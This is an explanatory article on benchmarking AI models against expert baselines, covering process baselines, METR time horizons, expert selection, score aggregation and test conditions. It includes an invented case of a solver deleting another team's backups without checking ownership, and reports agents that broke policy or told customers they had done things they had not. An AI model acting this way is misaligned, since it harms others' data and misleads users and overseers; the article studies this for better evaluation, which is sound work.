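# Comparing AI reasoning with recorded expert problem-solving

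## What an expert baseline is and what it can show

An expert baseline is a record of how skilled practitioners, such as accountants, chemists or software engineers, perform a task. Researchers judge AI models against this record, and evaluators call the people who attempt the task baseliners. Some comparisons test whether a model has reached a professional standard, others use the baseliners' times to estimate how hard a task is, and fewer examine whether a model works in a way that a professional would accept.

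An expert baseline includes only people who do the work in question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a broader baseline for general human ability, for which evaluators would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An expert baseline would exclude most of those adults.

Most baselines are outcome baselines, which record only results such as scores, times or costs. In a recent example, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 junior accountants to attempt simplified versions of tasks from an accounting benchmark that Barton's company, Mercor, had developed. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. These results do not show where an accountant went wrong or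 how the successful ones reached their answers.

Many benchmarks offer less than that. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 gave any human baseline, expert or otherwise. Of those, 47 gave a numerical score and one stated a time limit.

A process baseline also records the steps, decisions and reasons that led to the result. The classic source for one is the think-aloud protocol, a transcript of what a person says when asked to voice their thoughts while solving a problem. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) shows what such a protocol adds with a puzzle. A father, a mother and their son are together 80 years old, the father is twice as old as the son, and the parents are the same age. How old is the son? Two students both answered 16 but got there differently. One wrote down three equations and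 solved them. The other guessed that the father was 30, noticed that this made the son too old, and kept adjusting the guess until the numbers fitted.

A transcript of this kind is indirect evidence about thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that researchers should treat spoken reports like reaction times or eye movements, as data that a theory of the person's thinking has to explain. They did not assume that the speaker describes the process accurately.

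The closest thing to thinking aloud that a language model produces is its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, also called its chain of thought. The final solution resembles thinking aloud less closely. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps in models' internal traces and final worked solutions by type of mental activity. Steps that evaluate something made up 18.8% of the internal traces and 5.4% of the final solutions. A researcher who compared a final solution with an expert's think-aloud protocol would therefore find oddly little doubt in the model's text, and much of that would come from the choice of text.

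Even the internal trace may mislead. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and warns researchers not to assume that traces are faithful. A faithful trace can also be wrong, if the model relied on bad reasoning.

### A full disk

In an invented case, the disk on a database server is 96% full, and the database has begun to reject new data. Whoever takes the job has permission to extend the disk. A directory of old backups takes up much of the space. The backups belong to another team, but the directory's name doesn't show this.

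Solver A sees the directory, assumes the files are leftovers and deletes them. Solver B looks up who owns the files, learns that they belong to another team and extends the disk instead. The database recovers in both cases. Either solver could be a person or a model.

An outcome baseline that records whether service came back, and how quickly, gives both solvers the same mark, though A may well be faster. Counting the files afterwards would make A fail, but that check covers only this particular harm, and only if somebody has thought of it in advance. If A had instead extended the disk because that command came to mind first, without asking about the files, the two servers would end up identical, and no inspection of the end state could distinguish the solver who checked from the one who was lucky. A process baseline could, because it records the ownership lookup as a step.

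Some differences in process don't matter. The student who guessed at the father's age was slower than the one who used equations, but this did no harm. Solver A's process matters because it risked something that belonged to other people.

### Three questions a comparison can answer

**Is the model as good as an expert?** An outcome baseline is enough to answer this if people and the model attempt the same tasks under the same scoring rules. Barton's study compares models with 12 junior accountants on medium-length, well-defined tasks. It doesn't show how the models would compare with senior accountants, or on the less well-defined parts of the job. Readers can see those limits only if the report states who the baseliners were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, therefore calls for their number, qualifications and recruitment, and for their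 specific field if the report describes them as experts.

**How hard is the task?** This also needs only outcomes, but the expert plays a different part. The baseliners' working time becomes a measure of the task, and evaluators then ask how long a task a model can manage. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, built its time-horizon measure this way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, drew on more than 800 attempts by skilled baseliners, 2,529 hours of work in all, and fitted this curve to each model's results:

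$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here *t* is the typical time (the geometric mean) taken by people who succeeded at the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In early 2025, the horizon for OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported from METR's evaluations of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

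The time people take on a task is an inconsistent measure of its difficulty. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task's length depends heavily on who is timed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

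This measure also leaves out how solvers reached a success. In the full-disk example, suppose that Solver A took a shortcut and finished in 5 minutes, that Solver B took 20, and that both count as successes because the database recovered. The formula then uses the geometric mean of their times, 10 minutes, which makes the task look easier than it is for anyone who checks.

**Does the model decide in a way an expert would accept?** Only a process baseline can supply the standard for judging this. A decision is acceptable if a competent practitioner, looking at the information the model had when it acted, would have let it stand. The model need not decide as an expert would, since experts differ among themselves and a model may find a sound approach that none of them used.

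For safety, this question matters more than the other two. A model with an engineer's permissions can cause damage while reaching a correct result. A high score doesn't show whether it did, so a model that outscores every baseliner may still behave like Solver A.

There is good evidence that this happens in tests. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined three models on a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, where the model must follow a written policy. They checked, among other things, whether the model obeyed the policy and whether it had done what it told the customer it had done. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. Under the benchmark's original scoring, GPT-5, the strongest of the three, solved 58% of the retail tasks on all four attempts. When violations counted as failures, no model scored above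 24% on that measure in either setting. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar check on a related benchmark, in which 48 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 perfect-scoring runs breached the required procedure at least once.

These percentages call for some caution because a language model did the judging in Cao and colleagues' study, and their manual review also found faults in the benchmark itself. The models are well behind current ones, so the rates are weak evidence of how often today's systems take shortcuts. The measurement problem remains whatever the exact rates, because the benchmarks gave full marks to runs that broke the rules.

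Both studies also had a rulebook to check against. Much professional work has none, or has one that doesn't cover the difficult cases. For example, the invented company may have no policy that requires engineers to look up a file's owner before deleting it. Experienced engineers do it anyway, and a record of them at work may be the only version of that standard we can compare a model with.

Experts can instead grade the model's reasoning directly, which takes less work than recording their own. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), four chemists and chemical engineers answered test questions to provide an outcome baseline. A panel of five experts then graded the model's reasoning traces, 15 each, on points such as whether the answer followed from the trace without sudden leaps. Nobody recorded how the experts reasoned through the questions, so the graders had to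 judge the traces by their own standards.

Some large process baselines record people who aren't experts. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares model traces with 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from 236 people recruited online. The 30 problems required no special knowledge, and only 507 of the transcripts reached a correct answer. The transcripts are useful for studying how people reason, but they are a poor guide to how a model should handle a production server.

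### Where the practice comes from

Researchers studied experts at work long before language models existed. During the 1938 AVRO chess tournament, the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot began studying how players think (KWABC, *Adrianus Dingeman de Groot*). Alexander Alekhine, Max Euwe and Salo Flohr took part. The work became his 1946 dissertation and later the book *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 2008 edition). De Groot gave players a position, asked them to think aloud while choosing a move, and analysed the records of what they said.

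*An Example of Human Chess Play* (Newell and Simon, 1964) summarises the results. Players seem to have considered no more than about a hundred positions in up to fifteen minutes of analysis, and the number of positions did not distinguish strong players from weaker ones. Performance on a memory test did distinguish them. After seeing a board for three to seven seconds, a grandmaster could reconstruct it perfectly, while weaker players did less well.

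Allen Newell and Herbert Simon then compared one player's recorded protocol with the chess programs of the day. The programs examined between about 50 and about 800,000 positions. Newell and Simon concluded that a program searching thousands of positions was almost certainly working quite differently from a person. Such a program could still choose the same move.

Their later book, *Human problem solving* (Newell and Simon, 1972), turned protocol analysis into a full method. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes it in four steps. The researcher works out from the transcript how the person represents the problem and which moves they consider, then traces the person's path through those possibilities. The researcher then proposes rules that would explain each choice along the path, and finally runs the rules as a computer program to check whether it behaves as the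 person did. Percentages correct and solution times were of little use for this because they contain little information about the path. Ohlsson thinks the method fell out of use partly because it offered no systematic way to combine results from many people, which is a problem for anyone who wants a baseline rather than a description of one expert.

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students (the experts) and eight undergraduates (the novices) to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without solving any. The experts made 8.4 categories on average and the novices 8.6, but the experts took longer, at 45 seconds a problem against 30. Novices grouped problems that shared visible features, such as blocks on inclined planes, while experts grouped problems that the same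 law would solve, such as the conservation of energy. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that surface resemblance misled experts too, although experts relied mainly on the underlying principles.

In the 1980s, interest in expert problem-solving became commercial. Engineers wanted to build expert systems, programs that would perform a specialist's task using the specialist's knowledge, and they began by interviewing specialists. When a program gave a wrong answer, they showed the expert its steps and asked which piece of knowledge to correct. Van Someren and colleagues criticize this approach because people who do a job well often cannot explain how they do it, and some of what they say is false. For example, an architect asked how a design came about may describe the method taught in architecture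 school rather than what actually happened. Some engineers therefore recorded experts thinking aloud as they solved real problems, instead of relying on their explanations.

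## Choosing the experts and the figure that represents them

Anyone who collects an expert baseline must choose which experts to test, just as the builders of expert systems had to choose which specialist to record. They must then reduce the experts' scores to the single figure usually used in comparisons. Either decision can determine in advance whether a model "beats the experts".

### Ways to decide who is an expert

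Credentials are easy to check, but a task may need only a small part of the field a degree covers. For *Profiles of Experts' Cognitive and Metacognitive Processing*, Dinsmore, Zoellner and colleagues (2021) recorded eleven university scientists thinking aloud as they tried to explain a sealed box that released either more or less water than they poured in. All had doctorates, but none studied the movement of water. The researchers excluded engineering faculty because engineers might have found the problem familiar. That made sense for a study of experts outside their own fields, but the recordings would be a poor baseline for a model that does hydraulic engineering.

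Years of practice and seniority are also weak guides to accuracy, at least for estimates and forecasts. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) tested 76 people in natural resource management and found no clear difference in accuracy by age, title or affiliation. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) asked people to forecast whether published research findings would hold up when the studies were repeated, and found no detectable relationship between accuracy and education, publications or experience. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

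Colleagues may know who is good when a CV doesn't show it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) note that researchers who study decisions in the field usually rely on peer opinion to identify experts. For example, a fire captain counts as an expert if colleagues think a fire would have spread less with that captain in charge.

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether peer opinion predicts accuracy. In six workshops, 123 experts from fields such as medicine and ecology introduced themselves, privately rated how well everyone would do, and answered five to ten factual questions. The ratings rose with years of experience in every workshop but did not significantly predict accuracy in any. However, the groups had only 13 to 25 members, and in four of the six the more highly rated people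 were somewhat more accurate after discussion, so a moderate link remains possible. Some participants also had little more than a one-minute introduction to judge by, whereas fire captains have watched each other work.

A qualifying test has to measure the right skill, even if it looks more objective. In the replication study, a quiz on statistics and research practice did not convincingly predict accuracy, although the statistics questions showed more promise. A test can also be too easy to show which experts are better, because their scores bunch near the top. The scientists in Dinsmore and colleagues' study averaged 3.27 out of 4 on questions about scientific explanation, and the researchers took these high scores as support for calling the scientists experts.

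Measured past performance, such as a chess rating, is the best evidence of expertise where it exists. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002) points out that if there is a known right answer, you can pick whoever comes closest to it, but the fields that need experts rarely have one. In a short record, luck can also look like expertise. If 50 people toss coins to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get at least 15 right.

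### Where experience produces skill

Whether any of these methods can work depends partly on whether people can become good at the job. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed professional judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who chose well under pressure. They agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs available at the time reliably indicate what will happen. The person must also have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

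Firefighting comes fairly close to meeting the conditions. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and experienced commanders have seen many fires. Picking individual stocks fails the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that could predict how it will change. Long-range political forecasting fails it too, and the experts in one large study did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Intelligence analysts and psychotherapists may get good feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones tends to be late, sparse and ambiguous.

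Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his hunches seemed correct.

A profession can meet the conditions for one task but not for another. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Experienced auditors could therefore be a good baseline for a model that checks invoices but a poor one for a model that looks for fraud. The two conditions apply to intuitive judgement, so they matter less when an expert can recalculate a figure or run a test before answering.

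*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) shows how weak an expert baseline can be when the experts lack useful cues. Fifteen specialists predicted which version of a web page had won in real A/B tests, which show different versions to different visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they felt confident, so a model could beat them and still be barely better than a coin toss.

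### Testing for skill without an answer key

When nobody knows the right answers, an evaluator can still test whether a person's judgements are orderly. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, start from two requirements. An expert should respond differently to different cases and consistently to similar ones. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index (CWS) divides discrimination by inconsistency. For numerical ratings, the calculation is:

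$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}} = \frac{\dfrac{r}{k-1}\sum_i(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})^2}{\dfrac{1}{k(r-1)}\sum_i\sum_j(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i)^2}$$

The person rates *k* cases *r* times each. The rating of case *i* on occasion *j* is $x_{ij}$, the person's average rating for that case is $\bar{x}_i$, and the average of all their ratings is $\bar{x}$. The numerator grows as the person separates the cases more widely, and the denominator grows as their ratings of the same case vary more.

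Suppose two engineers rate the risk of three proposed server changes from 0 to 10, and rate them again a month later.

| Engineer | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, then 3 | 5, then 5 | 8, then 9 | 18.2 | 0.33 | 54.5 |
| B | 2, then 6 | 5, then 3 | 8, then 5 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

Their first ratings were identical, so a single round would have made them look equally good. The second round shows that B's ratings depend more on the day than on the change.

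This kind of inconsistency makes experts' judgements less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's past judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because a formula always gives the same answer for the same case.

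A high CWS doesn't show that the judgements are right. If Engineer A had reversed the scale, rating the safest change as the most dangerous, the index would still be 54.5. An engineer who rated each proposal by its length could also score very well. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009) asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the index. The pilots may have been no better at this task, or the index may not have measured what they knew.

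The index is therefore more useful for screening people out than for certifying them. It suits short judgements that people can repeat without remembering their first answer, so it would be hard to apply to a day-long programming task.

### How two recent benchmarks recruited

ByteDance Seed, an AI research group, combined several of these methods for *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and medicine. Every expert had at least three years of practical experience, and many held professional licences. Candidates first took an exam in their field. They then completed a trial task under the project's instructions, and a senior reviewer sent weak submissions back or rejected them.

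The trial is the more informative step because it tests people on the work they will do, which here meant writing the tasks, reference answers and scoring checklists. The screening gives a reason to trust the benchmark's standard for marking models, but it doesn't show how another lawyer or doctor would score on the same tasks. The instructions also steered the experts towards tasks that current models were likely to fail, so the models' scores may understate how well they do ordinary professional work.

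*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers recruited a separate group of experts to attempt the questions and matched each person's specialism to the subfields of the questions. About 74% of these experts held doctorates. They were right about 20% of the time, and the models were right between 14% and 26% of the time.

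The experts seem to have been matched to fields less closely than the description suggests. The published list of specialisms puts zoology under particle physics and educational technology under polymer chemistry, though some of those experts may have had a second specialism. The reported percentages also fit a group of 39, which would leave seven physicists to cover nine subfields of physics. If some experts were answering outside their fields, the 20% may understate what a specialist would score.

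However, closer matching might not have helped. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017) found that forecasters did no better, and possibly slightly worse, on the studies closest to their own expertise. They were more optimistic about work in their own area.

The 20% average also hides how much the experts' accuracy varied between questions. Sehwag and colleagues' experts predicted correctly about 5% of the time when they judged that nobody could predict the result without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they judged it highly predictable. The models' own ratings of predictability bore little relation to their accuracy. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference and make experts and models look roughly equal.

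### One figure for several experts

Suppose that experts' scores on a test follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. An evaluator hires a few of them at random and reports either their average or the best score. The expected best of *n* scores is

$$E[\max] = 60 + 10\,c_n$$

where $c_n$ is the expected largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.16 for five. The table also gives the 95% interval around the average, assuming that the scores collected have a standard deviation of 10.

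| Experts hired | Expected average | Expected best score | 95% interval on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 65.6 | ±89.8 |
| 5 | 60 | 71.6 | ±12.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 75.4 | ±7.2 |
| 20 | 60 | 78.7 | ±4.7 |

A model that scores 68 would exceed the expected top score among two experts but not among five. Its chance of outscoring everyone hired is 62% with two experts, 30% with five and 9% with ten. A claim that a model "beats the best expert" therefore means little unless the report says how many experts there were. Saying that the model outscores about 79% of experts in the profession is more informative, because in this example that percentage doesn't depend on how many are hired, although hiring more makes it easier to estimate.

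The best attempt also partly reflects luck. If stable differences in skill account for 36% of the variance in scores and the rest comes from having a good or bad day, the top scorer among five would average about 64 on a repeat of the test, down from 71.6. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, takes the best human attempt on each task. The average score of these attempts can exceed every individual expert's average, because different people may do best on different tasks.

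The **mean** doesn't drift upwards as the evaluator hires more people, but small groups estimate it badly. The interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the collected scores and $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier that allows for having estimated *s* from only a few people. For five experts the multiplier is 2.78, which gives 2.78 × 10/√5, or 12.4. If their average came out at exactly 60, the interval would run from 47.6 to 72.4, and a model at 68 would be neither clearly better than the average expert nor clearly worse. With two experts the interval is wider than the whole scale.

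*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that evaluators calculate in advance how many people they need. In this example, an evaluator would need about 34 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap between the model and the expert mean, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about ten experts. Both figures are based on an exact model score, so the evaluator would need more data if the model's score varied between runs.

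The **median** is safer when one person's result may be meaningless. If five experts score 55, 58, 61, 64 and 67, the mean and the median are both 61. If the lowest scorer's software crashes and that score becomes 0, the mean falls to 50 but the median stays at 61. The median is less precise, though, because it varies more than the mean in small samples from a normal distribution. It can also hide a real failure, so an evaluator should find out why someone scored 0 before choosing the median.

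A **pooled panel** combines the experts' answers before anyone scores them, and can be more accurate than its members. If five people are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right about 84% of the time.

Experts who share a training and a set of beliefs often make the same errors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a majority vote of the 15 specialists got 24 of 50 web-page tests right, no better than the specialists individually. Their answers had a correlation of 0.54, and a standard formula converts that into an equivalent number of independent experts:

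$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{15}{1+14\times0.54} \approx 1.8$$

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of such specialists would be worth fewer than two independent ones. Hiring people with different backgrounds would be better.

Panel size can distort comparisons as well. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a group of experts and a more junior group sorted research pitches into four quality levels. After screening, the juniors' majority vote was right 40.8% of the time and the experts' 39.7%. But the junior panels were larger, and when the researchers cut them to the size of the expert panels, their accuracy fell to 36.1%.

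Burgman and colleagues found that a group's average estimate was about as good as, or better than, that of its most highly regarded member. The comparison somewhat favors the group, because it uses the individual's answers from before the discussion and the group's from after it, and discussion improved accuracy in every workshop.

### Matching the experts and the figure to the claim

An evaluator should write down the claim first, including the kind of person it refers to, then recruit people of that kind and report the statistic that describes them. Choosing the statistic after seeing the scores often lets the evaluator find one that the model beats. The model's figure should be of the same type as the experts', because taking the best of ten runs raises the model's score just as taking the best of ten people raises the experts'.

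| Claim about the model | People to recruit | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| It does as well as a typical practitioner | Working practitioners from several employers | Mean or median, with an interval |
| It is better than most practitioners | The same, in larger numbers | Share of practitioners it outscores |
| It matches the best in the field | People with the strongest measured records | Their average over repeated attempts, and how many took part |
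| It could replace a review panel | Panels of the usual size and make-up | Accuracy of the panel's joint answer |
| It has reached general human ability | A representative sample of adults, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes | The whole distribution of scores |
| It makes decisions an expert would accept | People already trusted with the same permissions | Each expert's verdict on each decision |

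The last row needs separate verdicts because an average can make bad practice look acceptable. Suppose three in ten engineers in the full-disk example would delete the unfamiliar backups without asking whose they were. A model that did so 30% of the time would match the average engineer, but the team that owned the backups would lose them each time.

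## Giving experts and models comparable conditions

Well-chosen experts still make a misleading baseline if they work under much better or worse conditions than the model. An evaluator can give both sides identical instructions, tools and time, or let each work however suits it best. Identical conditions make a gap in scores easier to explain, but they can handicap the experts, who may have to work without software they normally rely on.

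The best conditions for the comparison depend on the claim. If the claim is that a model could take over an engineer's work, the engineer should have everything engineers have at work. If the evaluator only wants to rank tasks by difficulty, keeping conditions the same from task to task matters more.

### Time limits

A short time limit usually favours the model. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. AI agents worked on the same problems. Experts and agents began with the same starting solution, used a machine with one to six H100 graphics processors, and could score their progress as they went.

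The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, which probably explains their lead at two hours.

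The experts' 32-hour result is the best of several eight-hour attempts by different people, so it benefits both from more time and from picking the best of several experts. It doesn't show that one expert with four working days would have done twice as well as the agent.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave biologists up to five hours for each of three tasks that combined molecular biology with programming. Every model outscored the median expert on each task it attempted. On a task that involved programming a laboratory robot, the experts averaged 0.20, while two of the models scored a perfect 1.00 on every run.

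The biologists spent 175 hours in total, or almost five hours per submission, even if that total includes two incomplete submissions that the researchers excluded. Many of the experts were therefore probably close to the time limit when they stopped, and some might have scored higher with another day.

Limits on the model can favour people. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and counted any run longer than 250 steps as a failure. They found that agents past that point were usually stuck in a loop, so a higher limit would probably have changed little.

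If experts save their work at regular intervals, an evaluator can use one long session to estimate how they would have scored under shorter time limits. These estimates are only approximate, because people who know they have eight hours may spend the first two reading.

### Tools, the internet and help from AI

Giving experts and models the same tools can favour the model. Liu and colleagues framed all their tasks as programming problems, which suits a language model. A biologist designing DNA fragments would more naturally use a design tool or work by hand. The researchers required the experts to have at least two years of Python experience and corrected simple syntax errors before scoring, but several submissions still contained programming errors. They recommend letting experts use their normal tools, even if these differ from the model's.

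The model's tools also matter. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that when the organisation moved the same tasks to new testing software, GPT-4o's estimated time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, but two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the tasks with the old software. A poor scaffold therefore makes the model look weaker than it is, which favours the experts.

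If only one side has internet access, that side has an advantage. Removing it from both probably hurts the experts more, because the model has already learned from a great deal of published material in training. If both have access, either could find a published answer. Vidgen and colleagues turned web search off for the agents to keep results reproducible, and supplied all the files needed for each task.

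If experts secretly use AI, the baseline partly measures that AI. This usually raises the experts' scores and hides some of the model's lead. Liu and colleagues banned AI assistance. To check for it, they hired through Upwork, a freelance platform that can take screenshots of a worker's screen, and compared each submission with AI-generated answers. Neither check would reliably catch someone who consulted a chatbot on a phone and rewrote its answer.

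Some evaluators may want experts to use AI, because many experts now work that way. They are then comparing a model alone with an expert who has a model, and the result depends on which model the expert has. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6. Evaluators who report only that AI was allowed therefore leave out the choice of model, which could nearly halve the time experts need. An expert baseline of this kind also goes out of date as experts get better assistants.

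### Pay and effort

Poorly motivated experts make a model look better. Liu and colleagues paid experts $200 for each finished task, which came to $40 an hour for someone who used the full five hours. Payment depended on reasonable effort and not on the score, so an expert who submitted a mediocre answer after three hours earned more per hour than one who stayed to check the work. The researchers could set the models' effort directly and chose the highest level available.

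METR has played down its data on how often people succeed at long tasks because it thinks the participants had too little incentive to finish. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the data anyway. It compares models with people's actual success rates at each task length, rather than with a fixed rate such as 50%, and estimates that models will reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

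This method can produce strange results. A related discussion is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 845,000 years of nonstop work. According to the discussion, the horizons are very sensitive to the human data, although assuming a stronger human baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. Comparing models with people's real success rates makes sense in principle, but those rates are a poor measure of ability if people gave up because the pay wasn't worth it.

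### Familiarity and instructions

Experts who already know the material have an advantage in a direct comparison with a model. When task difficulty is measured by how long experts take, using experts unfamiliar with the material makes tasks look longer and so raises the model's time horizon. On METR's own software issues, outside contractors were much slower than the maintainers. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' results on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

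According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the organisation's current method, a two-hour task is best understood as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project could finish sooner.

A model may also know the material already if the task or its solution was online before training. Benchmark design can instead favour people. For example, the experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could try them on leading models and revise them to make them harder for those models.

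Comparable conditions also include practice. Before its measured runs, METR tries each model on a separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. Liu and colleagues' experts got no feedback between tasks. The researchers suspect that early feedback would have led some experts to spend more time checking their answers and less on background research. A few practice tasks with feedback would make the experts' preparation more like the models'.

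Experts and models need the same information about the goal and the scoring, since whoever knows more about the scoring has an advantage. METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions, but it also asks people to finish as quickly as possible, which is reasonable when the aim is to time them.

Rushing experts could distort a process baseline, however. In the full-disk example, an engineer in a hurry might skip looking up who owns the backups, and the recording would then make Solver A's behaviour look normal. Experts whose decisions will serve as a standard should work as they would on a live system.

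### Number of attempts

Counting only the best of several runs can make a model look much better than it is. Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task. On average, GPT-5.2 completed 23% of the tasks in a single run. It completed 40% at least once in eight runs, and 11% all eight times. The 23% is the fair comparison for an expert who attempts each task once.

People can't repeat a task as if it were new, so the fair comparison for eight runs of a model is eight different experts. An evaluator can also average the runs, as Liu and colleagues did with ten runs per model, and compare that average with the experts' mean.

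Repeated runs on the same task add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often a model's runs on the same METR task all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would be unanimous, but 83% were. Testing a model on more tasks therefore usually reveals more than running the same ones again.

### From human times to a time horizon

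METR fits its time-horizon curve to attempts by both people and models. Typically about four people try each task, and METR bases the task's length only on their attempts that reach a target score. Each model then tries every task several times, currently six.

The seven RE-Bench problems are an exception. METR rates each one at eight hours, and a model passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

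Many task lengths are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks because it had no valid measurement. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured times for only 5. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. Kinniment and colleagues have since reported newer measurements.

APEX-Agents gives some idea of how inaccurate such estimates can be. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks redid 96 of them from scratch. The estimated times for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours and the measured times 1.37, so the estimates were 24% too long. The paper gives 33% because it compares the measured times with the average estimate for all 480 tasks. Redoing the tasks also revealed minor problems in a tenth of them. Office tasks of an hour or two are a weak guide to day-long software tasks, so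 METR's estimates could be better or worse.

Some timing errors affect METR's results much more than others. Suppose the recorded time $t'$ is related to the correct time $t$ by

$$t' = a\,t^{\gamma}$$

Here *a* is an error that affects every task by the same proportion, and γ differs from 1 if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Putting the recorded times into METR's curve gives a horizon of

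$$h' = a\,h^{\gamma}$$

If every time is 24% too long, *a* is 1.24 and γ is 1. Every horizon is then also 24% too long, but the time it takes for horizons to double doesn't change. If γ isn't 1, the recorded doubling time is the true one divided by γ.

This supports METR's confidence in its long-run trend. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000. If the times were exact for the shortest tasks and the error grew steadily until the longest tasks' times were twice what they should be, γ would be about 1.075. A true doubling time of seven months would then appear as 6.5 months.

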